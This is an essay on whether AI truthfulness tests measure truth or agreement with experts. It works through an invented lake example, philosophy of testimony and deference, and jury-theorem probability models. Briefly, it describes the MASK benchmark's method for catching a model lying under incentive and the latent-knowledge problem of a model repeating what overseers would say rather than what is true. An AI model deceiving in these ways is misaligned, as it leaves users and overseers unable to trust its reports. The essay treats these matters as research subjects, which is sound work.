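# Truth, Expert Agreement and Calibrated Belief in the Evaluation of AI Truthfulness

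## What a truthfulness score can measure

Truthfulness evaluation tests whether what an AI system asserts is true. Most of it concerns language models, programs that learn to write by training on large amounts of text. People ask these models about medicine, law, history and their own tax returns, and often cannot check the replies. Researchers therefore give a model a list of questions and compare its replies with an answer key, the set of reference answers that determines which replies count as right.

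The writer of a truthfulness test can work out the answer to a sum, but normally has to look up the cause of a disease or the date of a manuscript in what specialists or reference works say. A high score on questions of the second kind may reflect knowledge of diseases and manuscripts, or only knowledge of what specialists say about them. The two usually match, but they differ when the specialists are wrong. Marking answers only as right or wrong also leaves out how confident the model was, which matters when specialists disagree.

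### Three replies about a lake

In an invented case, a hundred geologists have studied Lake Oren, and a journalist asks each of them whether it was once part of the sea. Eighty-five say yes and fifteen say no. The fifteen are right, but nobody in the story can yet prove it. The journalist then puts the question to three language models that have processed the geologists' work. Their answers are "Yes," "Most experts say yes," and "Probably yes, about 85%."

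The model's answer, "Yes", is a false claim about the lake, even though a careful reader of the geologists would have given the same answer.

The reply "Most experts say yes" is true because 85 out of 100 geologists say yes. A statement of this kind is an expert report, and its truth does not depend on whether the experts are right. A drill core from the lake bed could not make it false unless it changed the geologists' minds. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, gives the example of a system that reports what surveys of economists have found about the minimum wage. Such a system can be entirely truthful without taking a position on the minimum wage itself. The weakness of the reply is that it leaves the journalist's question open, and the journalist will probably believe that the lake was once part of the sea.

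"Probably yes, about 85%" is harder to give a single mark. It favors the wrong answer but leaves some probability for the right one. A forecaster who gives an 85% chance of rain has not necessarily made a mistake if the day stays dry, and judging her would require looking at all the other days on which she said 85%. The model may also have taken its number directly from the vote, although the share of experts who agree is not generally the probability that they are right. The wording also fits both sides of a distinction that Evans and colleagues draw between a probability stated with confidence, which tells the listener that further investigation would hardly change the figure, and an unconfident claim, which encourages the listener to look elsewhere.

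An examiner could mark these replies with any of three keys. The first gives the true answer, "no". The second gives the geologists' majority verdict, "yes". The third is about expert opinion, so the examiner also has to change the question to "Do most geologists say that the lake was once part of the sea?", to which the right answer is "yes".

| Reply | Key records the truth ("no") | Key records the majority verdict ("yes") | Key asks what experts think ("yes, most do") |
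|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Most experts say yes" | Nothing false in it, but no answer either | Right, if the examiner takes it as a yes | Right |
| "Probably yes, about 85%" | Leans the wrong way; wrong if only yes or no counts | Leans the right way; right if only yes or no counts | Right, but needlessly unsure |

Under the majority key, the same plain "Yes" is marked right instead of wrong. Worse, a fourth model that answered "No" would be marked wrong, even though it would be the only one with the correct answer about the lake. If the examiner had published that key as a test of truthfulness, the results would list the only true answer as false.

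### How the marking works

Whether a hedged reply gets credit depends on details that readers of a score seldom see. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test, as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which means the reply must be identical to the answer in the key. Other benchmarks use multiple choice, give partial credit, or have people or a second language model score the replies.

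A program that accepts only an exact match to "yes" would reject the answer "Most experts say yes". A marker that judges meaning has to decide what the phrase commits the model to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has its marking model treat "some people say" as no clear answer and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a clear one; "most experts say" falls somewhere between the two. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is more lenient towards non-answers and counts even "No comment" as truthful, because it asserts nothing false.

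The answer key itself can come from a vote. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a case in which experts compared pairs of replies from language models and the majority preference became the reference answer, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. According to *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), expert agreement is widely used to settle answer keys. This is deference-based scoring, which counts a reply as right if it agrees with experts or with works that report their views. The alternative is outcome-based scoring, in which an event, a measurement or a proof decides whether the reply is right. For Lake Oren, a sediment core with no trace of salt water might settle the question.

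### When the experts are right

Now suppose that the lake really was once part of the sea, and that the geologists vote exactly as before. The truth and the majority verdict are now both "yes", so the key that records the truth and the key that records the majority are identical, and any reply gets the same mark under both. The key about expert opinion has not changed, and "Yes" is right under all three. An examiner who looks only at the marks cannot tell a model that knows about lakes from one that repeats what geologists say.

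Truthfulness is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Intelligence is also a construct, and psychologists infer it from scores on puzzles. A test has construct validity to the degree that its score is good evidence about the construct. Bean and colleagues mention mathematics exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's success on them is poor evidence of how well it would handle harder numbers.

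Truthfulness is difficult to measure because a rival construct, agreement with experts, predicts the same marks on nearly every item. Test writers like settled questions, and experts are mostly right about those. Ren and colleagues, for instance, deliberately leave out questions whose answer is subjective or widely debated. That is sensible if the aim is a clean answer key, but it also removes many of the questions on which a true answer and an expert answer might differ. The items that could separate the two are those on which the experts are mistaken, and a test writer who has only the experts to go by cannot identify them. Checking whether the experts contradict one another does not help either. *No-Knowledge Alarms* concedes that logic gives no warning when all of them agree on the same mistaken answer. Such shared errors have a common cause; for example, all 85 geologists might have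 relied on one misdated shell.

The same ambiguity arises when developers use a key to train a model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that learns to say whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. If every label is correct, the model can fit the labels perfectly either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the model encounters only after training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on this problem, contain a similar example. Suppose a camera watches a diamond, and a thief may have taken the diamond and hacked the camera so that it still appears to be there. Because the picture is identical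 whether or not the diamond is safe, a model that simulates human judgement gives the same answers in both cases.

### Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy

Truthfulness means avoiding false assertions, whatever the speaker believes. A station guard who reads out the correct platform number from a board he thinks is broken speaks truthfully. Honesty means asserting only what one believes. If the guard misremembers the platform and sends a passenger to the wrong one, believing it is right, he is honest but untruthful. The model that says "Yes" about the lake may also be honest but untruthful. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the system itself finds most probable, and a system whose only evidence comes from the geologists could well find "yes" most probable.

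A speaker can always be honest but may lack the information needed to be truthful. Evans and colleagues still prefer truthfulness as a public standard for AI. Checking honesty requires establishing what a model believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, some models have. In a large system, there may also be no single part responsible for a falsehood, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. A developer who rewards a system for both honesty and some convenient falsehood may end up with a system that believes the falsehood.

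Accuracy is the share of questions on which a system's answer is in fact correct. A model that declines every question has an accuracy of zero, but it asserts nothing false and so isn't untruthful. Ren and colleagues apply the word "accuracy" to a model's beliefs instead of its answers. They first ask the model about a fact in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact several times in a neutral way and take a consistent answer as its belief. They count a lie when the first statement contradicts the belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief contradicts the answer key. This separation works well for honesty, because the key plays no part in that comparison, but their measure of accuracy still depends on whoever filled in the key.

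### Credence and calibration

People can believe something outright, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls full belief, or believe it to some degree. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* calls this degree a "credence". For example, someone who thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not might have a credence of 60% in rain.

Calibration means that claims given a certain probability turn out to be true about that often. A forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on roughly seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A single answer, such as "Probably yes, about 85%", is therefore neither calibrated nor miscalibrated on its own. If the model has said 85% on a hundred occasions and was right on about 85 of them, its answer about Lake Oren is one of the roughly 15 errors that good calibration allows. An examiner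 who checks the answers against expert verdicts, however, measures how well the model's confidence predicts those verdicts, and would count the Lake Oren answer as correct.

A model can be well calibrated and still word its claims badly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) objects that a model may be right on 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence and still state each of them as flat fact, so the reader never learns of the doubt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) treats the match between wording and inner confidence as a separate property, "faithful calibration", which does not depend on whether the claims are true. The difference between faithful and ordinary calibration is roughly the difference between honesty and truthfulness.

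### Deference and conformity

Deference means moving one's belief towards a source's view because one thinks the source is reliable. A patient defers when she worries less about a mole after a dermatologist has looked at it. Conformity means matching what others say whether or not their saying it is evidence that it is true, as when a dinner guest praises the soup because everyone else has.

A model that defers and a model that conforms could both answer "Yes" to the question about the lake, so a single reply cannot distinguish them. Changing the grounds for trust can. Suppose the journalist adds that 84 of the 85 geologists never examined the lake and took their view from the remaining one. The model that defers should become less sure, because it has much less evidence than it thought, while the model that conforms will answer as before, because 85 people still say yes.

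It also matters whom a model conforms to. Suppose most people in the town beside Lake Oren say the lake was never part of the sea, because they believe a local legend that a giant dug it with a spade. Their answer happens to be true, and the geologists' answer, that the lake was once part of the sea, is false. A model that repeats the popular answer earns the mark if the answer key records the truth, but not if it records the geologists' verdict. More often the experts are the better guide, and popular belief includes errors such as the idea that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

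Language models can easily come to conform to popular belief, since they learn from what people write. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the simple notion of "truth" that researchers find inside them as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Probes are small programs trained on labelled sentences to detect, from a model's internal states, whether the model represents a sentence as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe learns to predict the label, and that many properties besides truth can fit the labels on a given set of sentences. Among these properties, they list being both true and commonly believed separately from being accepted by the scientific community.

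A test writer can deal with popular errors by asking about common misconceptions, as Lin and colleagues did, and taking the answer key from better sources. A model that repeats folklore will then lose marks, but one that repeats textbooks will gain them, whether or not it would notice an error in a textbook. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) call for training probes on data that separates truth from the properties that usually accompany it. Levinstein and Herrmann think a researcher can remove some of these properties from the data but doubt that anyone can remove them all, because that would mean using sentences the researcher could no longer label with confidence.

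## Philosophical arguments about what expert testimony justifies

Deference makes sense only if another person's word can be a good reason to believe something. Philosophers call such words testimony, even when they are casual remarks. Most philosophers agree that people gain knowledge this way, as Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony*, and they argue mainly about how and when. David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. The question for deference-based scoring is whether everyone who has heard the experts ought to agree with them.

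### Whether trust needs reasons

Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and the hearer must have no outstanding reason for doubt. If a friend says he has bought a puppy, the hearer perceives that he said it, remembers that he has told the truth about his pets before, and infers that he has bought one. Testimony thus reduces to perception, memory and inference. The main argument for reductionism is that a weaker requirement would license gullibility, because someone could justifiably believe a random blogger on an unfamiliar website merely because she knew nothing against him.

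C. A. J. Coady and others object that nobody could collect the independent evidence that reductionism requires to show that people generally tell the truth. A hearer who checks Alice's word by asking Bill then needs Carly to vouch for Bill, and she doesn't have time to check all of history and biology herself. Elizabeth Fricker's version of reductionism requires only reasons for trusting this speaker on this occasion, which the hearer can get by, for example, going to see a puppy the speaker has mentioned. Small children remain a difficulty, since a three-year-old has little evidence about her parents' reliability and still learns from them. Fricker exempts children but keeps the requirement for adults. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suspects that even children have the evidence, because much of what they first hear concerns things in plain view, such as a toy under the piano, and they can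 see that the speaker sees them too.

Anti-reductionists, among them Thomas Reid, Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to. Reid compared testimony with perception, since people trust their eyes without first proving them reliable. He thought nature or God had also disposed people to tell the truth, believe what they hear, and have some sense of when a speaker deserves no trust. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, a hearer is entitled to accept anything intelligible that a speaker presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons against it. Burge holds that this entitlement does not come from experience.

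Critics of anti-reductionism answer with odd cases. In one, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook or to believe it, and believing it seems rash. Some anti-reductionists reply that a hearer must also watch for signs of error, and few people would know what those signs are in an alien's notebook. I think this reply works only by bringing back some of the knowledge about speakers that reductionists wanted hearers to have.

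A language model that has learned only from text is a difficult case for reductionists. It can work through a proof, but its reasons for trusting one historian over another come almost entirely from what other people wrote. A strict reductionist would have to say that the model has no justification for much of what it asserts about history, even if those assertions are accurate.

Goldman leaves the general dispute open, because evidence about the speaker matters on either view. A passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition deserves more belief if he is a mathematics professor than if he is nine years old. When two experts contradict each other, a default right to believe each one doesn't help the hearer decide between them, because he cannot believe both.

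### The novice's problem

John Hardwig argued that a layperson usually lacks the expert's evidence and could not assess it if she had it. He concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself" (quoted in Lackey 2018, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). In his view, the layperson's trust is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that she may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have her own reasons to think that the expert has good ones. For example, someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue can still know a good deal about the forensic scientist.

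The hard case is a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree. A novice, in Goldman's sense, either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them. She therefore can't check how often each expert agrees with her, as scientists do with their colleagues. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead.

A novice can listen to the experts' arguments. Most of the premises will be esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true, but she may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other never manages a reply. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, but warns that a well-coached witness can answer the same way. The warning applies even more to language models, which write quickly and smoothly on every subject.

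A novice deciding between two rival experts can count how many other experts agree with each. She can also find out what other experts think of the two, including what degrees and posts they have given them, and check both for interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

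Goldman's last source, and in his view perhaps the best, is each expert's track record. He argues that novices can use track records, even though marking an expert's past answers seems to require expertise, because a question that is esoteric at one time can be easy at another. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Outcome-based scoring relies on the same fact to let people test a forecaster, or a model, whose reasoning they could not follow.

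### Why repeated opinions add nothing

A majority answer key depends on counting experts, seemingly the simplest of the five methods. Goldman argues that the count can be worthless. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers give a novice no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone does.

He shows this with Bayes' rule, on which evidence moves a belief according to how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim that Lake Oren was once part of the sea, X the event that a first geologist believes it, and Y the event that a second does. The two opinions together multiply the odds of H by

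$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The first fraction measures how strongly the first geologist's opinion alone supports the claim. If the second geologist always copies the first, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and her opinion changes nothing. The fraction is also 1 if she repeats his view 80% of the time whether or not it is true, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. Her agreement adds support only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong. That could be because she drilled her own core, or because she listened to his reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found that they failed.

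A minority can therefore outweigh a majority if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists merely because they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices should presume experts independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman thinks this too generous, because people in one field very often take their views from the same third person. Similarly, if three language models have learned from the same textbooks, their agreement about the lake may be little more evidence than one model's answer.

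In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions never add weight. He objects that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound, so the doubt has to be about when its conditions hold. One exception arises when followers are choosy about whom they follow and the novice does not know how good their guru is. A guru with many choosy followers is more likely to be good, so their number is evidence for the novice even if they now repeat whatever he says. Similarly, if 84 geologists copied a colleague, their agreement is better evidence if they picked him for his record on lakes than if they picked him because his paper came up first. How much a partly dependent opinion is worth is a question for probability models.

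### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Suppose the novice has found an expert she has good reason to trust. Philosophers disagree about how much weight she should give to any thoughts of her own about the lake.

On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, the expert's verdict replaces the hearer's own reasons. The hearer still remembers her reasons but is not allowed to weigh them. Zagzebski compares her to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He knows that he is in a hurry and that tickets are expensive, but he weighs neither in deciding to stop. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticizes the view and calls it a "Hobbesian approach".

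Raz's argument for preemption concerns track records. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than the hearer on some set of questions, and the hearer gives the authority's view extra weight but sometimes overrules it, she makes mistakes at her own, higher rate when she overrules it. She reaches the authority's level only by always following it. Zagzebski adds experiments in which rats and people predict the next flash of a light that is green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so if their guesses are unrelated to the sequence, they are right on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, of the flashes.

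Lackey defends the total evidence view, on which an expert's word is one piece of evidence that the hearer weighs with everything else she has. She points out that a person could match the rats without setting any reasons aside, by giving the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighed her other reasons. A person could even beat them by following the authority except when she is certain that it is wrong. This second point holds only if the hearer is right more often than the authority in those cases, a condition that Lackey does not state and that cranks don't meet, however certain they are.

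Lackey also objects that if a trusted pastor declares that women are morally inferior to men, preemption seems to require his listener to set aside everything she knows about women. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can make the listener stop regarding the speaker as an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey replies that the listener can recognize the claim as outrageous only by using the background knowledge she was supposed to set aside, so she must have been weighing that knowledge after all. Lackey adds that preemption does not make clear what to believe when two authorities disagree, and that someone who loses faith in an authority after relying on him alone for years has very little evidence left.

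In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's answer fails, because a reason with no weight cannot overturn anything. The version he developed with Jan Constantin treats preemption as a familiar kind of defeat. Someone looking at red widgets has reason to think they are red. If a trustworthy colleague says that the widgets are under a red light, their appearance stops being evidence about their colour, and looking at them repeatedly will not help. Grundmann argues that a layperson's reasons likewise stop being evidence once an expert has given a verdict.

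He argues that a layperson who adds her own evidence to an expert's verdict will end up at least slightly away from the expert's degree of belief. He thinks this shift is most likely a mistake, because the expert has most likely considered that evidence already, and with more skill. She may have counted the same evidence twice or given it the wrong weight. A pupil who hears from Einstein that simultaneity is not absolute should not depart from his view because of her everyday experience of simultaneous events, since Einstein had that experience too.

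Grundmann states three conditions that the argument requires. The hearer must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the same evidence would permit more than one rational answer. Grundmann thinks these conditions usually hold when a layperson meets an expert. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also defends a restricted version, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

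Grundmann has a good reply to the complaint about outrageous verdicts, which is that some of them are true. If a rope tied tightly round the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it could stand about 1.9 metres above the surface all the way round, because its radius would grow by 12 divided by 2π. Most people would guess that it still lay almost on the ground, so a listener who rejected every expert claim that struck her as absurd would wrongly reject this one.

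### A hearer who has found a mistake

The most useful case on which the two views differ is that of someone who has found a specific error the experts made. Suppose the 85 geologists who think Lake Oren was once part of the sea all rely on one fossil shell from its shore. Vera, who looks after the town museum, finds an entry in an old ledger, which the geologists have never seen, showing that a schoolteacher brought the shell home from a seaside holiday.

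Zagzebski's version of preemption gives the ledger no weight as long as Vera still regards the geologists as authorities on the lake, which is hard to accept. Grundmann's version gives it full weight, because it is relevant evidence that the experts lack. The total evidence view also gives it heavy weight, because it removes the majority's grounds for saying that the lake was once part of the sea, though it does not prove that the lake never was. If the fifteen dissenters have reasons that do not involve the shell, Vera may well be right to side with them.

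Without the ledger, Vera has only the geologists' published paper, and she finds a step in the dating of the shell that looks invalid. The geologists wrote that step, so they already know about it. Grundmann describes a very similar case in which a student on an introductory logic course sees that an argument is clearly invalid, but his instructor, too hurried to explain, tells him that it is valid. Grundmann thinks the student must accept the instructor's verdict. By the same reasoning, Vera's impression of the paper has no weight, however often she rereads it. Lackey would give her impression some weight, but would presumably expect the geologists' verdict to outweigh it in most cases.

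Much depends on what kind of step it is. Grundmann limits preemption to reasons that belong to the expert's own field, and he distinguishes fields by their methods. If the mistake is in the statistics and Vera used to teach statistics, she may rely on what she knows. This leaves a fairly narrow dispute over whether someone less skilled in a field than the experts, looking at the same evidence, should give her own reading of it any weight. I would not trust most amateurs who think they have refuted a geology paper, and Grundmann's advice would work well for them. But Vera can point a geologist to a specific mistake, and the geologist may then see it too. The total evidence view allows for that kind of correction more easily, since it lets her give her doubt some weight before anyone has confirmed it.

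### Deference to AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the same dispute to people who consult AI systems. He argues that some systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", because authority consists of superior reliability in a field and an ability to help others reach the truth, and a system might have both without having beliefs. He then considers AI Preemptionism, the view that a user should let such a system's output replace her own reasons.

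Raz's argument supports deferring to an AI system as an authority, which is tempting because a narrow medical system can be very accurate and never gets tired. Lange thinks the standard objections to such deference are worse for machines than for people. An authority may have missed something the user knows, and a system's impressive record makes users assume that it has missed nothing. An authority may also keep people inside a corrupt community, and algorithms that choose what users see can do this without their noticing. A doctor who defers to a colleague's diagnosis usually learns some of the reasons for it, whereas an opaque system may give her only the diagnosis.

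Lange proposes instead that the user should treat the system's output as a contributory reason, which she adds to her own. She defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange expects this approach to maintain human experts' skills, to give a reason for human oversight that does not depend on ethics, and to explain why some distrust of AI is rational. He also thinks few current systems meet the standard for authority, though some medical imaging systems come close.

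The proposal is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, as Grundmann would recommend. Lange's exception for reasons that the system did not consider is almost the same as Grundmann's exception for evidence that the expert lacks. The worry about experts losing their skills is a good reason to keep doctors reading scans, but it does not show that a doctor who defers today is more likely to be wrong about today's patient. Lange's complaint that AI systems give no reasons applies better to an image classifier than to a language model, which will give reasons when asked, though they may not be the ones that produced its answer.

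### What each view implies for marking

Lange considers a user who defers to a machine. In a truthfulness test, an examiner compares the machine's answers with those of experts, so the same views can also be applied to the question of what a model should answer.

According to the preemption view, the experts' verdict should replace a novice's own reasons, so her ideal answer is the experts' answer. If every geologist puts the probability that the lake was once part of the sea at 90%, a novice who says 80% has made a mistake, because she could only have reached 80% by reusing evidence the geologists had already weighed. On this view, an answer key that records expert verdicts fairly measures how well a novice has responded to authority, though it still does not measure truth. Preemption gives an examiner little guidance when the experts disagree, and an 85 to 15 vote does not by itself determine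 whose verdict should replace the novice's reasons.

On the total evidence view, the right answer for a person depends on what else she knows. Vera with her ledger and a tourist with a guidebook can both reason perfectly and give opposite answers about the lake. An examiner who has only the majority verdict will mark Vera wrong and give her the same zero as a wrong guess. To mark her fairly, he would have to know about the ledger, or at least ask her why she disagreed. Grundmann's restricted preemption has the same consequence, since it also lets Vera use the ledger. So an expert key can be defended as a measure of good reasoning only for answerers who have no evidence that the experts lack.

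### Whether a language model is a novice, a peer or an expert

It is not settled whether a language model can be any of these. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, report that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs as people do. They set the question aside and define an epistemic AI agent by what it does. Such an agent pursues goals, like finding out the truth, without constant human input, and it changes what people know. This definition is enough for marking answers, because an examiner can compare a model's reliability with an expert's without deciding whether the model believes anything.

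In his account of expertise, Goldman separates the primary questions in a field, such as whether Lake Oren was once part of the sea, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows only the answers to secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. An expert in the strong sense also has many true beliefs about the primary questions and can work out true answers to new ones. A language model that has read the whole literature on Lake Oren could be a weak expert of a kind that no human geologist has time to become. It should be very good at answering secondary questions, and the reply "Most experts say yes" answers a question of that kind.

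It is harder to judge from a score whether a model has strong expertise. Grundmann remarks that nobody would call a person an expert if her reliability came entirely from trusting real experts or books. A model that accurately repeats textbooks fails this condition and one that reasons its way to new results meets it, so whether a model counts as a strong expert will vary by field and even by question. On a proof that it can check line by line, a model may be a peer of the mathematicians or better. On the question about the lake, where it has neither the shell nor a drill core to examine, it is closer to a novice who reads a lot.

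If the model were the geologists' peer, meaning that it was as likely to be mistaken as they were, their disagreement would give both sides a reason to doubt. Lackey describes the usual argument that peers who disagree should withhold belief because neither has grounds for preferring their own view. In *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, Grundmann rejects both that approach and the total evidence view, and argues for preemption between peers too. Under both his view and the usual one, a peer should not adopt the other side's view just because the other side has the title of expert.

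Grading a model against expert verdicts therefore assumes that the model is a novice. To find out whether the model is reliable enough to be justified in disagreeing with experts, an examiner must score its answers against outcomes, on questions like the one about the eclipse.

### Repeating a verdict and asserting it

A speaker may have a correct and justified answer that she still should not give as her own. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose patient Derek has had severe abdominal pain. Nancy, a very competent colleague, reads his scans on Matilda's day off. Before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek flatly that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda knows this from Nancy's testimony.

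Lackey thinks Matilda still should not have said it that way. Her knowledge is second-hand, because it all comes from Nancy, and isolated, because she knows almost nothing else about the case. Derek will reasonably assume that a specialist who makes such a statement can answer questions about it, but Matilda could not tell him what the scans showed. She could properly have said that Nancy had read the scans and diagnosed cancer, which would have told Derek whose judgement it was.

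*Expert assertion and knowledge*, a reply to Lackey, rejects this argument, arguing that science could not work under such a rule. Researchers divide their labour, so experts constantly assert results that they know only from other researchers. The reply is persuasive about scientific papers, where a reader can usually follow a citation back to whoever did the work, but Derek can't do that with a bare diagnosis. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, argue instead that Matilda lacks a kind of understanding, which more knowledge of the same sort would not give her.

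A language model that says "Lake Oren was once part of the sea" may be in Matilda's position or in Nancy's. It will usually have read some of the geologists' reasons as well as their conclusion, so its knowledge is seldom as isolated as Matilda's. But the reasons may be second-hand too, and a model could repeat the argument from the shell without seeing that the whole case fails if the shell came from somewhere else. An examiner could test for this by telling the model about the ledger. An answer key that contains only the diagnosis would give the same mark to Nancy, Matilda and a receptionist who overheard them.

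## Probability models of when agreement with experts tracks truth

A majority of experts may be far more reliable than any one of its members, or no more reliable at all, depending on how accurate the experts are and how much they rely on one another. Probability models quantify both factors. The same arithmetic applies to a language model's score when the answer key contains some of the experts' mistakes.

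### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these models in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every member has the same probability *p* of being right, where *p* is greater than one half. Members err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't change the probability that another is mistaken. The votes then behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Condorcet's theorem is that the majority's probability of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each geologist is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict of three geologists is right 64.8% of the time and that of 101 about 98%.

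The theorem concerns how often majorities are right in the long run. An examiner who already has the votes wants to know how likely this particular verdict is to be right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, works this out with Bayes' rule. If the experts recognize a true "yes" and a true "no" equally well, each vote for "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote for "no" divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so the result depends only on the margin *m*, the number of votes by which the majority wins:

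$$\text{odds after the vote} = \text{odds before the vote} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

Suppose the hundred geologists at Lake Oren are independent, each is right 60% of the time, and nothing favoured either answer before they voted. They vote 85 to 15 that the lake was once part of the sea. Since 0.6/0.4 is 1.5 and the margin is 70 votes, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the power 70, or about two trillion to one. A listener who took the 85% vote for an 85% probability would be much too cautious. On the same assumptions, a vote of 52 to 48 would justify a credence of about 84%.

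List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. The large jury's verdict is more likely to be correct, though it looks less convincing, because its margin is 14 votes and the small jury's is 12. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the odds that the verdict is correct are about 292 to 1 for the large jury and 130 to 1 for the small one. List also shows that Condorcet's own formula left out the odds before the vote. If only one lake in a thousand was ever part of the sea, a 52 to 48 vote that a particular lake was part of it would raise the probability to only about 0.5%.

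The calculations above assume that *p* is known. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson instead start with a range of possible competences and use the vote to update how likely each one is. The size of the jury then matters as well as the margin. For instance, if every competence from 50% to 100% is initially equally likely, the unanimous jury of 12 has about a 99.99% probability of being right, while the jury of 1,000 has only about a 67% probability, because its nearly even split suggests that the jurors are hardly better than chance.

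Experts also differ in accuracy. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the best way to combine independent answers to a yes/no question is to weight each source by the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), where *x* is its accuracy. A geologist who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time. If all sources are equally accurate, the best rule is a simple majority vote. However, an examiner can measure accuracy directly only on questions whose answers they already know.

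The Lake Oren vote should also make him suspicious. A hundred independent experts who are each right 60% of the time would produce at least 85 correct votes only about once in 20 million questions. If he sees such a vote, either the geologists are much better than he thought or they are not independent.

### Experts who share their sources

Goldman's guru, whose followers add nothing to his opinion, is an extreme case of dependence. Suppose that the 85 geologists all repeat one source, the 15 all repeat another, and each source is right 60% of the time. The vote is then effectively 1 to 1, so the odds are even and a listener has learned nothing about the lake. If instead the 85 repeat one source and each of the 15 has investigated independently, the effective vote is 1 to 15, and the odds are 292 to 1 against the majority. Because the same 85% share can occur when the majority is almost certainly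 right or almost certainly wrong, a listener cannot use the share as a credence.

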